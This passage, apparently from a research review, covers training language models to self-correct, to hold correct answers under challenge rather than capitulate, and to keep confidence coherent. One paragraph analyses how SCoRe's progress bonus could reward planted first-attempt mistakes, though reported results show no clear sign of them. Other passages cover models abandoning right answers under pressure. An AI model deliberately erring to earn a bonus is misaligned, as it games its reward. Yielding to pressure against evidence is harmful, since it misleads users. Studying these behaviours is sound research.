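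| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| Imitating corrections and right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe, their own method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

When the model was trained only on examples of successful corrections, it changed more right answers to wrong ones. When the training included examples of right answers left unchanged, one version stopped making changes that affected whether an answer was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts, also taught it to change its answers rarely.

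SCoRe trains the model in two stages. The first improves its second attempts while keeping its first attempts close to the original model's. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (second attempt's score − first attempt's score),

where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and α is ideally above 1. The bonus is positive for a correction and negative for a spoiled answer.

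The model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts before training but rose by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers, although the trained model also had fewer mistakes to correct.

The bonus could reward the planted mistakes discussed in the previous section. Two right attempts score 2 in total, while a wrong attempt followed by a right one scores 1 + α. If the training credits the whole total to the first attempt, an α above 1 makes a corrected mistake score higher than two right answers. The results show no clear sign of planted mistakes. First attempts at the mathematics problems were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. On programming problems, the bonus lowered first-attempt accuracy only from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt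 accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

SCoRe trained the model for only one round of correction, with no user arguing for a different answer. When Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) applied SCoRe to Qwen3-8B in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, it didn't reduce capitulation. Qwen3-8B dropped a right answer under challenge in 10.3% of all cases before training, 12.2% after SCoRe, and 13.9% after training only to answer questions correctly.

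Abbasloo and Cheng of Microsoft Research argue that knowing when to hold a position and when to yield is a separate skill that needs its own training. In their method, the model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its answer as strongly as it can, without knowing whether the answer is right. It then rules on whether the objection's answer is correct and gives a final answer. The reward covers the first answer, the ruling and the final answer, but not the objection. It is reduced by 0.5 if the model drops a right answer, or keeps a wrong one when the objection had the right answer.

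This cut the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B dropped a right answer to 1.0%. The researchers also tested the model against 17 challengers, 15 of them outside models that it had never trained against:

| | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Gemma-2 9B, before | Gemma-2 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends right when only the model was right | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Ends right when only the challenger was right | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |
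| Average of the two | 68.7% | 71.1% | 59.2% | 72.5% |

Although the two penalties were equal, much of the change was from one kind of error to the other. After training, both models failed to end on the right answer in almost half of the cases where only the challenger had been right. Accuracy across the whole test still rose by 12.3 points for Qwen and 15.4 for Gemma, but the gain depends on how often challengers are right. In cases where exactly one side is right, Qwen would gain only 2.4 points if that side were the challenger half the time. Qwen would do worse than before training if the challenger were right in more than about 54% of these cases, and Gemma would do worse above about 63%. Challengers may be right much less often than this when a capable model talks to ordinary users, but perhaps not when a weak model talks to experts.

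The models also became better at telling good challenges from bad ones, though the improvement was much clearer in Gemma than in Qwen. When Abbasloo and Cheng made the original Gemma model switch as rarely as the trained one, it was still 4.4 to 7.5 points less accurate against outside challengers. The content of the objections mattered too. On nine public benchmarks, Qwen gained 5.9 points when it trained on objections to its own answers, but only 2.7 when the objections were unrelated to its answers.

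All of these questions had answers that a program could check, and the prompt asked the models to judge each challenge before answering. Ordinary users won't ask for that judgment and may be upset, insistent or vague, so the results don't show how the models would respond to social pressure.

Any method of this kind also depends on how well the model can tell when it is right. Lee measured this by steering Qwen3-4B to keep or change its answer according to an estimate of whether the answer was right. Perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but the best estimate from inside the model raised it by only 0.4. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of steering, in which the model itself identifies which words in the prompt are pressure and which are evidence.

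### Training for coherence

The last remedy is to train the model to have the martingale property, which means that its confidence doesn't drift predictably. This training doesn't require correct answers, because the developer compares the model only with itself. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer visible when the model gave the next. If a model has the martingale property, the probability of each option, averaged over many such sequences, should stay the same throughout. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

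Kim and colleagues reduced this drift by adding *seed answers* to the prompt, which they collected by asking the model the same question several times separately. They also reduced it by fine-tuning the model with a *self-consistency loss*. The model predicts the probabilities of its next answer and of answers a few steps later, and the loss penalizes the earlier prediction for differing from the later one, which is held fixed. The model therefore learns to begin with the probabilities it would otherwise have drifted toward.

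Both methods reduced the drift, and combining them worked best. The effects on accuracy and calibration were less clear. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require common sense:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| After fine-tuning, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 |

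Fine-tuning with five seeds improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On a set of science questions, however, the model fine-tuned with one of the seeds had a larger calibration error (0.194) than the original model had when it answered directly (0.125).

The second row shows that stable beliefs can be inaccurate. Without seeds, the model's probabilities became stable, but its accuracy was 28 points lower than when it answered once. The self-consistency loss doesn't account for this because it never uses the right answer. A model that gives a wrong option a 90% chance at every step has perfectly stable beliefs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilizes beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness".

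Seed answers could even strengthen a mistake. If a model picks the same wrong option 80% of the time, there is a 94% chance that at least three of its five seeds will be that option. The mistake then appears several times in the model's context before it answers, and earlier experiments suggest that having even one of its own answers in context can make a model too confident.

*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) takes a more favorable view, treating a model's internal consistency as a measure of its quality. It considers questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently, and looks for the model closest to the original that answers them all alike. Comparing answers across wordings can expose errors, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. But it matters which answer the model settles on. If training makes a model always give its most common answer,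 a model that was right under six wordings out of ten will be right under all ten, while one that gave the same wrong answer under six will be wrong under all ten.

Models in Kim and colleagues' experiments received no new information between answers, so stability was the right goal. The experiments don't show whether a model trained this way would still revise its answer when given good evidence. Researchers could find out by repeating the test with an adviser of known accuracy, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and checking whether the model's confidence changes by the amount Bayes' rule requires.
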